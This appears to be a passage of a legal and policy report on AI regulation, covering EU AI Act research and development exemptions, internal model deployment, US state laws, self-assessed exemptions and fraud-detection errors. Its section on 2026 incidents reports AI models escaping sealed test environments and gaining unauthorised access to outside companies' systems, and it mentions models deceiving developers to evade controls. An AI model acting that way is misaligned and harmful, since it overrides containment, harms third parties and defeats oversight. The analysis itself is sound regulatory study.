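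| Does it cover testing in real-world conditions? | Article 2(6) does not mention it | No |

The difference matters when scientists use a system for years. Google DeepMind helped build a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. Article 2(8) would exclude the work of building it, but might stop applying once biologists began to use it. Article 2(6) can exclude the model as long as science remains its only purpose.

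### Science and product development

The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which suggests that a company working on its next product can rely only on the exemption in Article 2(8).

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for a way to distinguish scientific research from product research. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production in a pilot plant is product research. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, derives two tests from this, based on the scale of the work and its purpose.

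Some AI safety research passes both tests easily. For example, researchers sometimes train a small model to behave deceptively, then check whether safety training removes the deception. They do this under controlled conditions and don't plan to sell the result. A system that finds ways to use a company's AI chips more efficiently fails the purpose test, because it directly improves the company's production of models.

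Pistillo doubts the test of scale, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is used for science. The test of purpose is also difficult to apply, because the same result can add to general knowledge and serve a product. For example, an internal system might invent a new training method that its owner publishes in a journal and then uses for its next chatbot.

Recital 159 of the GDPR supports a wider meaning of "scientific" because it includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. But a research project keeps most of its duties under the GDPR, while Article 2(6) of the AI Act removes all duties under that Act, which is a good reason to read Article 2(6) more narrowly.

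The words "specifically" and "sole" narrow the research exclusion further. Under Recital 25, any other AI system used for research stays under the Act. A historian who transcribes old letters with a commercial chatbot is not using an excluded system, but this makes no practical difference to her because transcription is not a high-risk use. Recital 109 is more lenient toward people who use general-purpose models for science, whether or not the models were built for it. Pistillo objects that a recital cannot override an article.

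A research model probably loses the exclusion if its makers let anyone download it, because they can no longer ensure that it is used only for science.

### Where development ends

Under Article 2(8), a company can train, test and change a product as often as it likes without following the AI Act, although other EU laws still apply. The limits of this exemption were unclear from the start. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions*, reported that companies and lawyers were already asking how the Act would apply during development.

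The only testing the exclusion explicitly leaves out is testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Suppose a company has written software that ranks job applicants. The exclusion still applies if the company runs the software on last year's applications in its own office. If an employer runs it on current applicants, that is probably a real-world test, even if the employer ignores the rankings.

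Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for testing systems on the high-risk list in the real world. The company must register the test and submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, which normally has 30 days to object. It generally needs participants' informed consent, must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations, and must report serious incidents. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. Testing under these rules does not count as putting the system into service, so most of the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

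These rules are written for planned tests, and Article 60 has no procedure for a laboratory test that reaches the outside world by accident.

### Models that never leave the company

AI companies often use a model themselves long before they sell it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A company may also decide never to release a model. Whether Article 2(8) still applies while a model is used only internally depends on whether internal deployment counts as "putting into service".

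The EU AI Act can almost certainly apply to AI systems that a company uses only internally, because its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Otherwise, a large employer could avoid the high-risk duties by writing its own recruitment software instead of buying it. But most of the systems that AI companies use internally face few duties, because coding assistants and research agents are generally not on the high-risk list.

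This question matters much more for general-purpose models. Companies that make the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control and cyber offence, according to a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026). These duties begin when a company places a model "on the market". The Act's article on scope refers to putting systems, but not models, into service.

That wording is the main argument for leaving internal models out. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 adds an exemption for a company's own model if

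- the company uses it for purely internal processes;
- those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others; and
- the use does not affect people's rights.

The law firm Weil concludes from this that the Act "generally" does not apply to purely internal models if they meet the conditions.

Pistillo defends the opposite view with another sentence from the same recital. Under that sentence, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. A company's staff can do little with a model until someone connects it to an interface and tools, so nearly all internal use involves such a system. The European Commission supports part of this argument in its answers to common questions, which explain that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system. Freshfields notes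 that the Commission's guidelines also give use in some internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

Pistillo also finds it odd that, under the narrower view, the Act would apply to an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not to one built on the company's most powerful general model.

The weak point in Pistillo's argument is its heavy reliance on Recital 97. A court can use a recital to interpret "placing on the market", but the phrase ordinarily suggests a product that somebody outside the company can obtain. He concedes that a very broad reading would leave little difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

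The conditions in Recital 97 make it hard to defend a complete exemption for internal models. A model that writes much of the code for a company's chatbot may well be essential to a product, and one that screens the company's job applicants affects their rights. No court has ruled on this, but the best reading is probably that the Act covers models a company relies on for its ordinary business and not those it is only studying.

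A company might also try to avoid the Act by keeping a model on American servers and blocking its European staff from using it. Sharing the results with an office in Paris could still bring the system under the Act, because of the rule on output used in the EU. But that rule refers to systems, so it is again unclear whether the Act covers the model itself.

### The incidents of summer 2026

These questions were largely theoretical until 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*. They compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

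Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's later finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". She argues that the Act may cover such models even though OpenAI did not sell them.

Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

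OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but might not require one for a future incident, because a model could break into a company and do too little damage to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident.

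According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code written in the programming language Ruby. If that report was compulsory, the Act already applied to at least some events during testing, which some lawyers dispute.

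### Requests for information and possible investigations

The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It gained these powers days after the first of the incidents became public, as Tech Policy Press pointed out.

The Commission used them for the first time that month, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

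By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic were known to be among the companies facing questions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Virkkunen had told the Act's scientific advisers that the first requests covered, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

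OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the models had entered any organisation based in the EU.

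### Does the Act cover an escape?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the legal dispute public. Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service.

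An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the Commission compares such an incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell has the better argument about escapes. A company places a model on the market or puts a system into service by supplying it, and losing control of it is not supplying it. An escaped model could affect a market without having been placed on it. The rule on real-world testing does not cover escapes either, because it applies to trials that a company runs to collect data about a system's intended use. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation,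 which makes it hard to apply to models that have not formally reached the market.

The Commission has a stronger argument that does not depend on the escape. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, a company that sells a model in the EU must also have managed the risks of training and testing it. Pistillo likewise distinguishes the early duties for a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers purely internal models.

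For OpenAI, the answer may therefore differ between the two models. Euronews reports that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, but Faegre Drinker describes only one of OpenAI's models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, Article 2(8) could not exclude further tests of it, because it covers only work before release. The internal research model was probably outside the Act if OpenAI used it only in experiments. If engineers in a European office also used it for daily work, the arguments for covering internal deployment would apply.

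Fining a company would also be difficult because the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines for them, and EU law generally forbids retroactive punishment. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission could show that the company was still failing to manage the risk in August. For a large company, the maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk duties.

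Other laws apply whatever the Commission decides. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law and that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating both companies. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. Hacking laws usually punish people who intend to break in, so they are poorly suited to accidents. Gori sees a similar problem in EU product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without the manufacturer's consent. A court would then have to decide how much effort the company should have made to prevent that.

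### Universities and frontier developers in American state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train "frontier" models, even if they keep the models in-house. A frontier model is one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers how it manages catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of these models. It must also send regular summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state's emergency services office.

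But SB 53's incident rules have their own research exemption. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. A model could therefore break into another company's computer systems without creating a duty to report, even though the rules on internal use applied to the model throughout.

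New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, but accredited colleges and universities do not count as developers to the extent that they are doing academic research. SB 53 has no such exemption.

The difference has little effect for now, because hardly any university could afford to train a model of this size. The revenue threshold alone would not exempt many of the largest universities, which take in more than $500 million a year. The New York exemption could matter if several universities pooled their money or a government paid for the computing power.

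A company's pure science laboratory might be exempt under Article 2(6) of the AI Act but not under the RAISE Act, which requires both an academic institution and academic work. The RAISE Act exempts universities only "to the extent" that they do academic research, so a university would lose the exemption for a commercial service based on its research model. Universities are usually exempted because their experiments affect few outsiders. That reason doesn't hold for a model that can leave its test environment, because a campus network won't necessarily contain it any better than a company's would.

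Colorado's 2024 law, which was not specific to frontier models, would have protected two kinds of research. One clause closely followed Article 2(8), including its limit on real-world testing. Another covered public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest that followed ethics and privacy laws and federal rules for protecting human subjects. Regulators could have checked those conditions more easily than a company's claim that its only purpose was scientific.

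### Research under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to research, but it relaxes particular duties and, under Article 89, requires safeguards in return. Researchers must use no more personal data than they need, and work with data that does not identify people if that is enough for the project. If it isn't, they may be able to replace names with codes.

In exchange, an organisation can generally use data for research even if it collected the data for another purpose, and can keep it for longer. EU or national law can also limit people's rights to see and correct their data, and to restrict or object to its use. Such limits are allowed only if these rights would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, so one patient's request to correct a record would rarely justify a limit.

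Article 89 also deals sensibly with mixed purposes. If an organisation uses the same data for research and for something else, the exceptions apply only to the research. Suppose a company studies how people phrase medical questions and uses the same conversations to improve a health chatbot it sells. It may be able to limit some of its users' rights in the study, but not in the product work. Under Article 2(6), a second purpose removes the whole exclusion, so the GDPR gives a company less reason to hide one, though somebody still has to check how the company divides the work.

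In November 2025, the Commission proposed defining scientific research in the GDPR and stating that such research may also serve a commercial interest. This would mostly confirm what Recital 159 already suggests. Companies that train models on personal data would have a clearer argument for calling the work research, but they would still need a legal basis and the required safeguards.

### What a narrower exclusion would cost

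If lawmakers simply removed Article 2(8), much of the harm would fall on security research. A company can't complete a conformity assessment before it starts testing, because the tests provide the evidence for the assessment. Researchers who train a model to misbehave could never show that it behaves properly. If testers needed the same approval as for a real-world trial, they might have to wait 30 days before testing whether a model can exploit a software flaw that criminals are already using.

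New duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that never tests whether its model can hack will have no escapes to report, and a customer may be the first to discover the ability. Companies might move their most revealing tests outside the EU, which would fit some of the tactics in the avoision taxonomy.

These are strong arguments against applying the whole Act to laboratories, but they don't justify having no containment rules. The Commission's comparison with a virus is useful because EU law regulates research on genetically modified microorganisms even inside the laboratory. Researchers must assess the risk, match the containment to it, notify the authorities and report accidents. Biologists have worked under such rules for decades. But the official who spoke to Euronews promised not to enforce the AI Act until something has escaped.

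A similar rule for AI could require a company to isolate dangerous tests, monitor them, keep logs and tell regulators promptly if a model reaches an outsider's system. It could apply only to the most capable models, whose developers already spend heavily on training. A doctoral student who studies deception in a small model would have no new duties. Most independent researchers who look for weaknesses in other companies' chatbots don't train frontier models, so they would have no new duties either.

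Companies may not do enough voluntarily. The Act's scientific advisers told Virkkunen that leading laboratories had inadequate security practices and that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. Lawmakers could encourage companies to report incidents by treating prompt reports leniently and punishing concealment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that he wants clearer rules and fines large enough to deter violations, rather than a ban on research.

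Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict models' internet access until companies fix their safety problems. The remaining drawback of restricting access is that a model may behave differently on a simulated network, so testers could miss an ability that matters on the real one. A company that needed the open internet for a particular test could ask permission first, as it already must to try out recruitment software on real applicants.

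## Who decides that a system is exempt and who checks

Under most exemptions, the organisation that benefits decides first whether it qualifies, and an outsider may check later. A company decides for itself that its model is still in development, for example, and a bank decides that its software is a fraud detector. How well this works depends on whether the organisation records its decision and whether anyone has the power and time to read the record.

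### The provider's own assessment

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets the provider of a listed system take it out of the high-risk class if it meets any one of the four conditions described earlier. No authority has to agree first. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission adds that a provider who meets one condition need not also show that the system is harmless, even if some risks remain. The conditions therefore carry all the weight, and the Commission interprets them narrowly:

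| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files visa documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed report | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Compares completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposes outcomes in live cases |
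| Prepares an assessment | Shows an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends an outcome in the case |

Under the draft, a provider can't qualify for an exemption just by requiring a person to sign off on the result. Human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory, but it doesn't make a system low-risk by itself.

A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting their reliability is. The rule applies even when the system wasn't mainly built to judge the people it profiles. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that compares a company's hiring decisions with its earlier ones could normally be exempt, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters. A customs tool that assesses containers from their routes and contents doesn't profile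 anyone, because it evaluates goods.

The profiling bar excludes most software used to find suspects or cheats, so providers of such software are more likely to argue that it isn't on the high-risk list, or that national security puts it outside the Act. They don't have to register either argument.

### What the register will show

The Commission says the written assessment that Article 6(3) requires should describe the system's purpose, name the high-risk use it falls under, explain which condition it meets and show that it does not profile anyone. The public sees only the entry in the EU database.

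The original form for that entry asked for a short summary of the provider's grounds and a list of the countries where the system was available. The 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union deleted both items. The entry still names the condition that the provider claims, so researchers will be able to count how many providers claim a "narrow procedural task", but not judge whether any of them is right. The deletions save providers very little work, because they still have to write out their grounds in full for the assessment.

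If a national equality body becomes suspicious of a system, another of the amendments lets it request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if the body needs them for its work. But without the list of countries, the body can't tell from the register whether the system is on sale in its country.

Under Article 49 of the EU AI Act, entries in the register's non-public section for police, migration and border systems leave out the description of the data a system uses and how it works. Only the Commission and designated national authorities can read these entries. If a provider has exempted a police system under Article 6(3), the entry also omits the condition the provider relied on, so an inspector has to ask for the assessment to find out why the system is exempt. Secrecy is a weak reason to leave gaps in a section that only officials can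 read, although a full catalogue of police methods would attract hackers.

### Split systems and disclaimers

The draft guidelines treat a system split into parts as one system, so a part can lose its exemption even if it meets one of the four conditions on its own. In the earlier example, the program that extracts facts from job applications would be high-risk along with the program that scores them.

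The rule is easiest to apply when one provider designs all the parts. If three companies each sell one part, it may be that none of them intended the combination, and the register could list three harmless-looking tools under three names.

Providers can't rely on a ban on high-risk uses in their terms of service if the European Commission or a national authority can point to sales material that promotes those uses. A product presented as suitable for almost anything also counts as intended for high-risk uses, unless the provider limits it clearly and consistently in all its documents.

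Market surveillance authorities can enforce these requirements, but none has had to judge an Article 6(3) claim, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

### Waivers in US federal agencies

American agencies also classify their own systems, but they report the results to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the same memorandum (M-25-21) that leaves out national security systems, requires minimum practices for high-impact AI, such as testing before use.

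An agency can avoid the practices by finding that a use isn't high-impact because the AI's output is not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects. Its chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular use, but must find in writing that following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A waiver is easier to challenge than a claim under Article 6(3), because the agency has already admitted that the use is high-impact and must defend dropping a specific safeguard.

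Agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They designated 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* finds that only 16 systems have a reported appeal process and that, for each required safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies gave no information. A blank field doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the agency tested its system.

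These totals don't include a count of waivers, which agencies report separately under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). An older figure gives some idea of the demand for relief. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that, under President Biden's rules, OMB gave agencies an extra year to follow the required practices for 206 uses. Agencies said they had trouble arranging independent evaluations and completing impact assessments. Unlike waivers, which agencies grant themselves, these extensions needed OMB's approval and only postponed the safeguards.

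The number of excluded uses is also unknown. The public inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Biden's rules required aggregate figures for uses that agencies did not list individually, but BABL AI found no clear date for publishing those figures.

Agencies also seem to apply the definitions differently. FedScoop found substantial variation in how they disclose high-impact uses. It also reported that NASA's inventory grew by about 2,260% in a year, to 425 uses. That growth accounted for more than a fifth of the government's total increase, and it probably partly reflects how NASA counts uses.

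### Certificates and commissioners in Britain

British data protection law has a national security exemption that an organisation can claim for itself. If the organisation wants proof, a cabinet minister or senior law officer can sign a national security certificate, which is conclusive evidence that the data it describes needs the exemption. Police can use certificates as well as intelligence agencies. In 2007 the home secretary signed one so that London's police could use live data from the city's congestion-charge cameras for counter-terrorism.

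The minister who issues a certificate belongs to the government that wants the exemption, so outside checks matter. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, publishes a record of certificates, though their text can stay secret. Anyone directly affected by a certificate can appeal to a tribunal, which can cancel it if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it.

Norman Baker, a member of parliament, won such an appeal in 2001 after asking the security service MI5 whether it held a file on him. The tribunal found the certificate too broad because it let MI5 refuse to confirm or deny that it held a file on anyone who asked, without considering whether answering would do harm. But someone whom a secret model has flagged for questioning at an airport, having made no such request, is unlikely to know that there is anything to appeal against.

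Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can act without a complaint. His office includes senior judges, who must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them, and inspectors with access to the agencies' records. The commissioner reports every year, and the government publishes the report without its secret parts. The need for secrecy would justify limiting review to a few inspectors with security clearance, and Britain's system is close to that.

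Even inspectors with full access can miss a serious problem. In 2019 the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner found that MI5 had unlawfully handled intercepted data in one of its computer systems. MI5 had known about the problem well before it told him.

The commissioner supervises surveillance powers rather than AI. His inspectors can therefore examine a model that searches intercepted messages, but no law requires the agency to test the model to a set standard first. Agencies also still classify some data themselves. Since a 2024 amendment, lighter rules have applied when they hold datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A judge approves a category of such data, and the agency decides which datasets belong in it.

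### What happened when New York employers decided

New York City's Local Law 144 offers rare evidence on organisations that decide for themselves whether an AI law covers them. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. It applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer that thinks its tool does not meet this test does not have to tell anyone.

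For their 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5% of the total, and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the rest had broken the law, because some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered.

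State auditors then examined the city department's enforcement of the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 possible cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that they criticised both the department's reviews and its handling of complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department did little to look for violations itself but has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. The sample is small and the 17 cases are unproven, but they suggest that the department missed problems even at companies it had chosen to examine.

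The city has a similar problem with its own software. A later state audit criticised it for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools. This is only partly reassuring, because the number would rise as agencies used more AI, even if they left many tools out of their reports.

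New York's experience is an imperfect guide to the AI Act. A New York employer decides only about its own hiring, while a provider's decision under Article 6(3) affects every customer. New York's fines are also much smaller, at no more than $1,500 per violation. And an employer has a reason to stay silent that a provider with a confidential assessment doesn't, because publishing an unflattering audit may attract discrimination lawsuits.

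The New York employers most closely resemble European providers who decide that their systems aren't on the high-risk list at all. Neither group leaves a public record of its decision. Article 6(3) should work better because it requires a public record.

### Kmart, Bunnings and the test of necessity

Australian law allows companies to judge for themselves whether they need people's consent to collect biometric data. They don't need consent if they have reason to suspect unlawful activity connected with their business and reasonably believe that collecting the data is necessary to take appropriate action. Kmart, a chain of discount stores, decided that this exception covered its use of facial recognition to combat refund fraud.

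Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, reviewed that decision in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (2025). She found that Kmart had used the system in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022. Cameras captured the face of everyone who entered and everyone who came to the returns counter. If a customer wanted a refund without a receipt, staff could quickly find footage of that person arriving, presumably to see whether they had brought the item with them. The system also compared faces at the counter with a shared list of people suspected of earlier refund fraud.

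Kind accepted that refund fraud was unlawful, that Kmart had good reason to suspect it, and that the manager responsible genuinely believed the system was necessary. But the belief also had to be reasonable, so she considered how well the system worked, what alternatives Kmart had, and whether the benefits were proportionate to the loss of privacy.

Much depended on the definition of the "appropriate action". Kmart's definition included checking whether a customer was on its list of suspects. Kind rejected this as circular, because a company that defines its action as matching faces will always need to collect faces. She defined the action as detecting and preventing fraudulent returns, which allowed her to ask whether Kmart could do this another way. The same reasoning would help a European regulator when a provider has written a convenient purpose into its own documents.

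The system was unsuitable for some of the five fraud techniques that Kmart described and had significant limits with the others. Kmart had planned to review its effectiveness after a year of continuous use, but said the pandemic had disrupted this. SBS News' *Unlawful* reports that Kind concluded Kmart could not reasonably have believed that the benefits outweighed the effect on customers' privacy.

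Kmart's owner, Wesfarmers, replied that threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85% between August 2024 and March 2025, while other threatening incidents rose by 28%, according to iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*. These figures show that refund counters can be dangerous places to work, but not that facial recognition made them safer, because Kmart had switched the system off two years earlier and had used it in only about a tenth of its stores.

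Bunnings, a hardware chain with the same owner, compared the faces of people entering its stores with a database of people it considered high-risk (Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*). Kind ruled against it in 2024. On 4 February 2026 a tribunal overturned the main part of her decision and held that Bunnings did not need customers' consent, because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft (Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*).

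*Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, from Australia's privacy regulator (OAIC), sets out the tribunal's reasons. The tribunal noted that Bunnings stores are large and sell many products, such as axes and drills, that can serve as weapons. It also gave Bunnings credit for limiting and protecting the data, some of which the company kept for only milliseconds.

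Bunnings qualified for the exemption but still had other obligations. According to the OAIC, the tribunal agreed with Kind that Bunnings had failed to inform customers properly, and held that it should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. That assessment would have shown in advance that the exemption applied.

The two outcomes are compatible because protecting staff from violence justifies a greater intrusion than saving money on refunds, and because Bunnings had better evidence. But Kmart has also asked the tribunal for a review, which was still undecided when Ragtrader's *Bunnings scores in FRT appeal, Kmart awaits verdict* reported on the Bunnings case.

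Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* states the critics' fear in its title. Kind did not appeal, but she warned retailers that the ruling was not "a green light". A shop with ordinary shoplifting and no record of violence would struggle to rely on it. The greater danger is that such a shop will decide it qualifies anyway and nobody will test the claim for years. Kmart scanned its customers for two years before the regulator opened an investigation. Kmart stopped four days later, but the ruling came only in August 2025. It ordered an apology and the eventual destruction of the data, but no fine.

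### Which check catches which tactic

Each of the four ways in which an exemption can spread calls for a different check:

| Tactic | Check most likely to catch it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a system's purpose | A regulator or court that compares the label with what the system does | It often comes years later |
| Splitting a system into parts | The rule that treats the parts as one system | The authority must know about all the parts |
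| Using an exempt tool for a regulated task | An inspection of the customer, or a complaint | The provider's documents describe only the intended use |
| Moving work to an exempt body | Inspectors with access to that body, such as Britain's | Few countries let them examine AI as such |

The AI Act's rule on work done "on behalf of" public authorities helps with outsourcing but leaves a gap. The Commission's draft gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires it to. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system isn't high-risk policing software, even though the police may receive its findings. A government could therefore move some detective work out of the high-risk class by requiring companies to do it instead of hiring them.

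Registers alone are a poor way to catch any of these tactics, because each entry repeats what the provider claims. They are more useful as lists for choosing which systems to inspect. Suppose a market surveillance authority picked 50 exempted systems at random and found that ten of them should have been high-risk. The true share of wrong claims among all registered exemptions would then probably lie between about 10% and 34%. This range is wide, but it would be the first real estimate of how far regulators can trust providers' own assessments. Random selection would also give every provider some chance of an inspection, even if nobody complained. British inspectors could sample an intelligence agency's datasets in the same way without making any of them public.

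## Errors and discrimination found in fraud-detection systems

Most of a fraud detector's flags may well be wrong, even if it works as intended. Fraud is usually rare, so a system that wrongly flags only a small share of honest people can flag more of them than fraudsters.

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them commit fraud. A system flags 80% of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest claimants.

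| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |

About 14% of the flags are correct (800 ÷ 5,750), whereas random checks would find fraud 1% of the time. The system is therefore useful for choosing which files to open, but an agency that treated a flag as proof would punish about six innocent people for every guilty one.

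Let b be the share of claimants who commit fraud, s the share of fraudsters whom the system flags, and f the share of honest people whom it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

sb ÷ (sb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose 1% of claimants commit fraud, and a system flags 80% of them along with 5% of honest claimants. Only 14% of the people it flags will have committed fraud. Catching every fraudster would raise that share only to 17%, but cutting the proportion of honest claimants flagged from 5% to 1% would raise it to 45%. If 20% of claimants committed fraud, 80% of the people flagged by the original system would be fraudsters. A model tested on files with a high proportion of known fraud can therefore look much more accurate than it will be in ordinary use.

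The formula also explains many arguments about discrimination. Suppose 2% of one group and 1% of another commit fraud, and the system has the same s and f for both. Honest people in the two groups run the same risk of a false flag, but a flag is correct 25% of the time in the first group and 14% in the second. A system that makes mistakes can't have the same s, f and share of correct flags for both groups unless they commit fraud at the same rate.

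### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency treated automated flags as proof of fraud. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a computer system that compared claimants' reports with their employers'. If the records conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. According to Government Technology, the state charged quadruple penalties, so many people owed tens of thousands of dollars. The state then took money from their wages and tax refunds.

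State auditors criticised MiDAS, the fraud-detection system used by Michigan's unemployment agency, in 2016. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that they told the agency to explain its accusations better. The agency then rechecked its files with the US Department of Labor. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases by August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

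In Michigan, 93% of the state's accusations were wrong, which is different from saying that it accused 93% of claimants. The equivalent figure in the opening example is 86%, so Michigan's result is not very unusual for an automatic search for something rare. Most of the damage came from penalising people before anyone had looked at their files.

The 93% figure covers the worst cases, which were decided by computer (Associated Press, 2017). The agency then began rechecking about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017, it had reversed 47.5% of those it had rechecked that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

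Robert Charette gave later totals in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of 40,195 fully automatic findings, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of 22,589 findings in which a person took some part. Human involvement probably reduced errors, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a very high error rate. None of these figures compares groups of claimants, so they are evidence of error but not of discrimination.

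Michigan officials refused to explain the mistakes and would neither confirm nor deny that faulty data from an older computer had contributed to them. They kept MiDAS but required a person to verify each fraud finding. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 the state also agreed to a $20 million settlement with people it had falsely accused.

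### Risk scores in Rotterdam and Sweden

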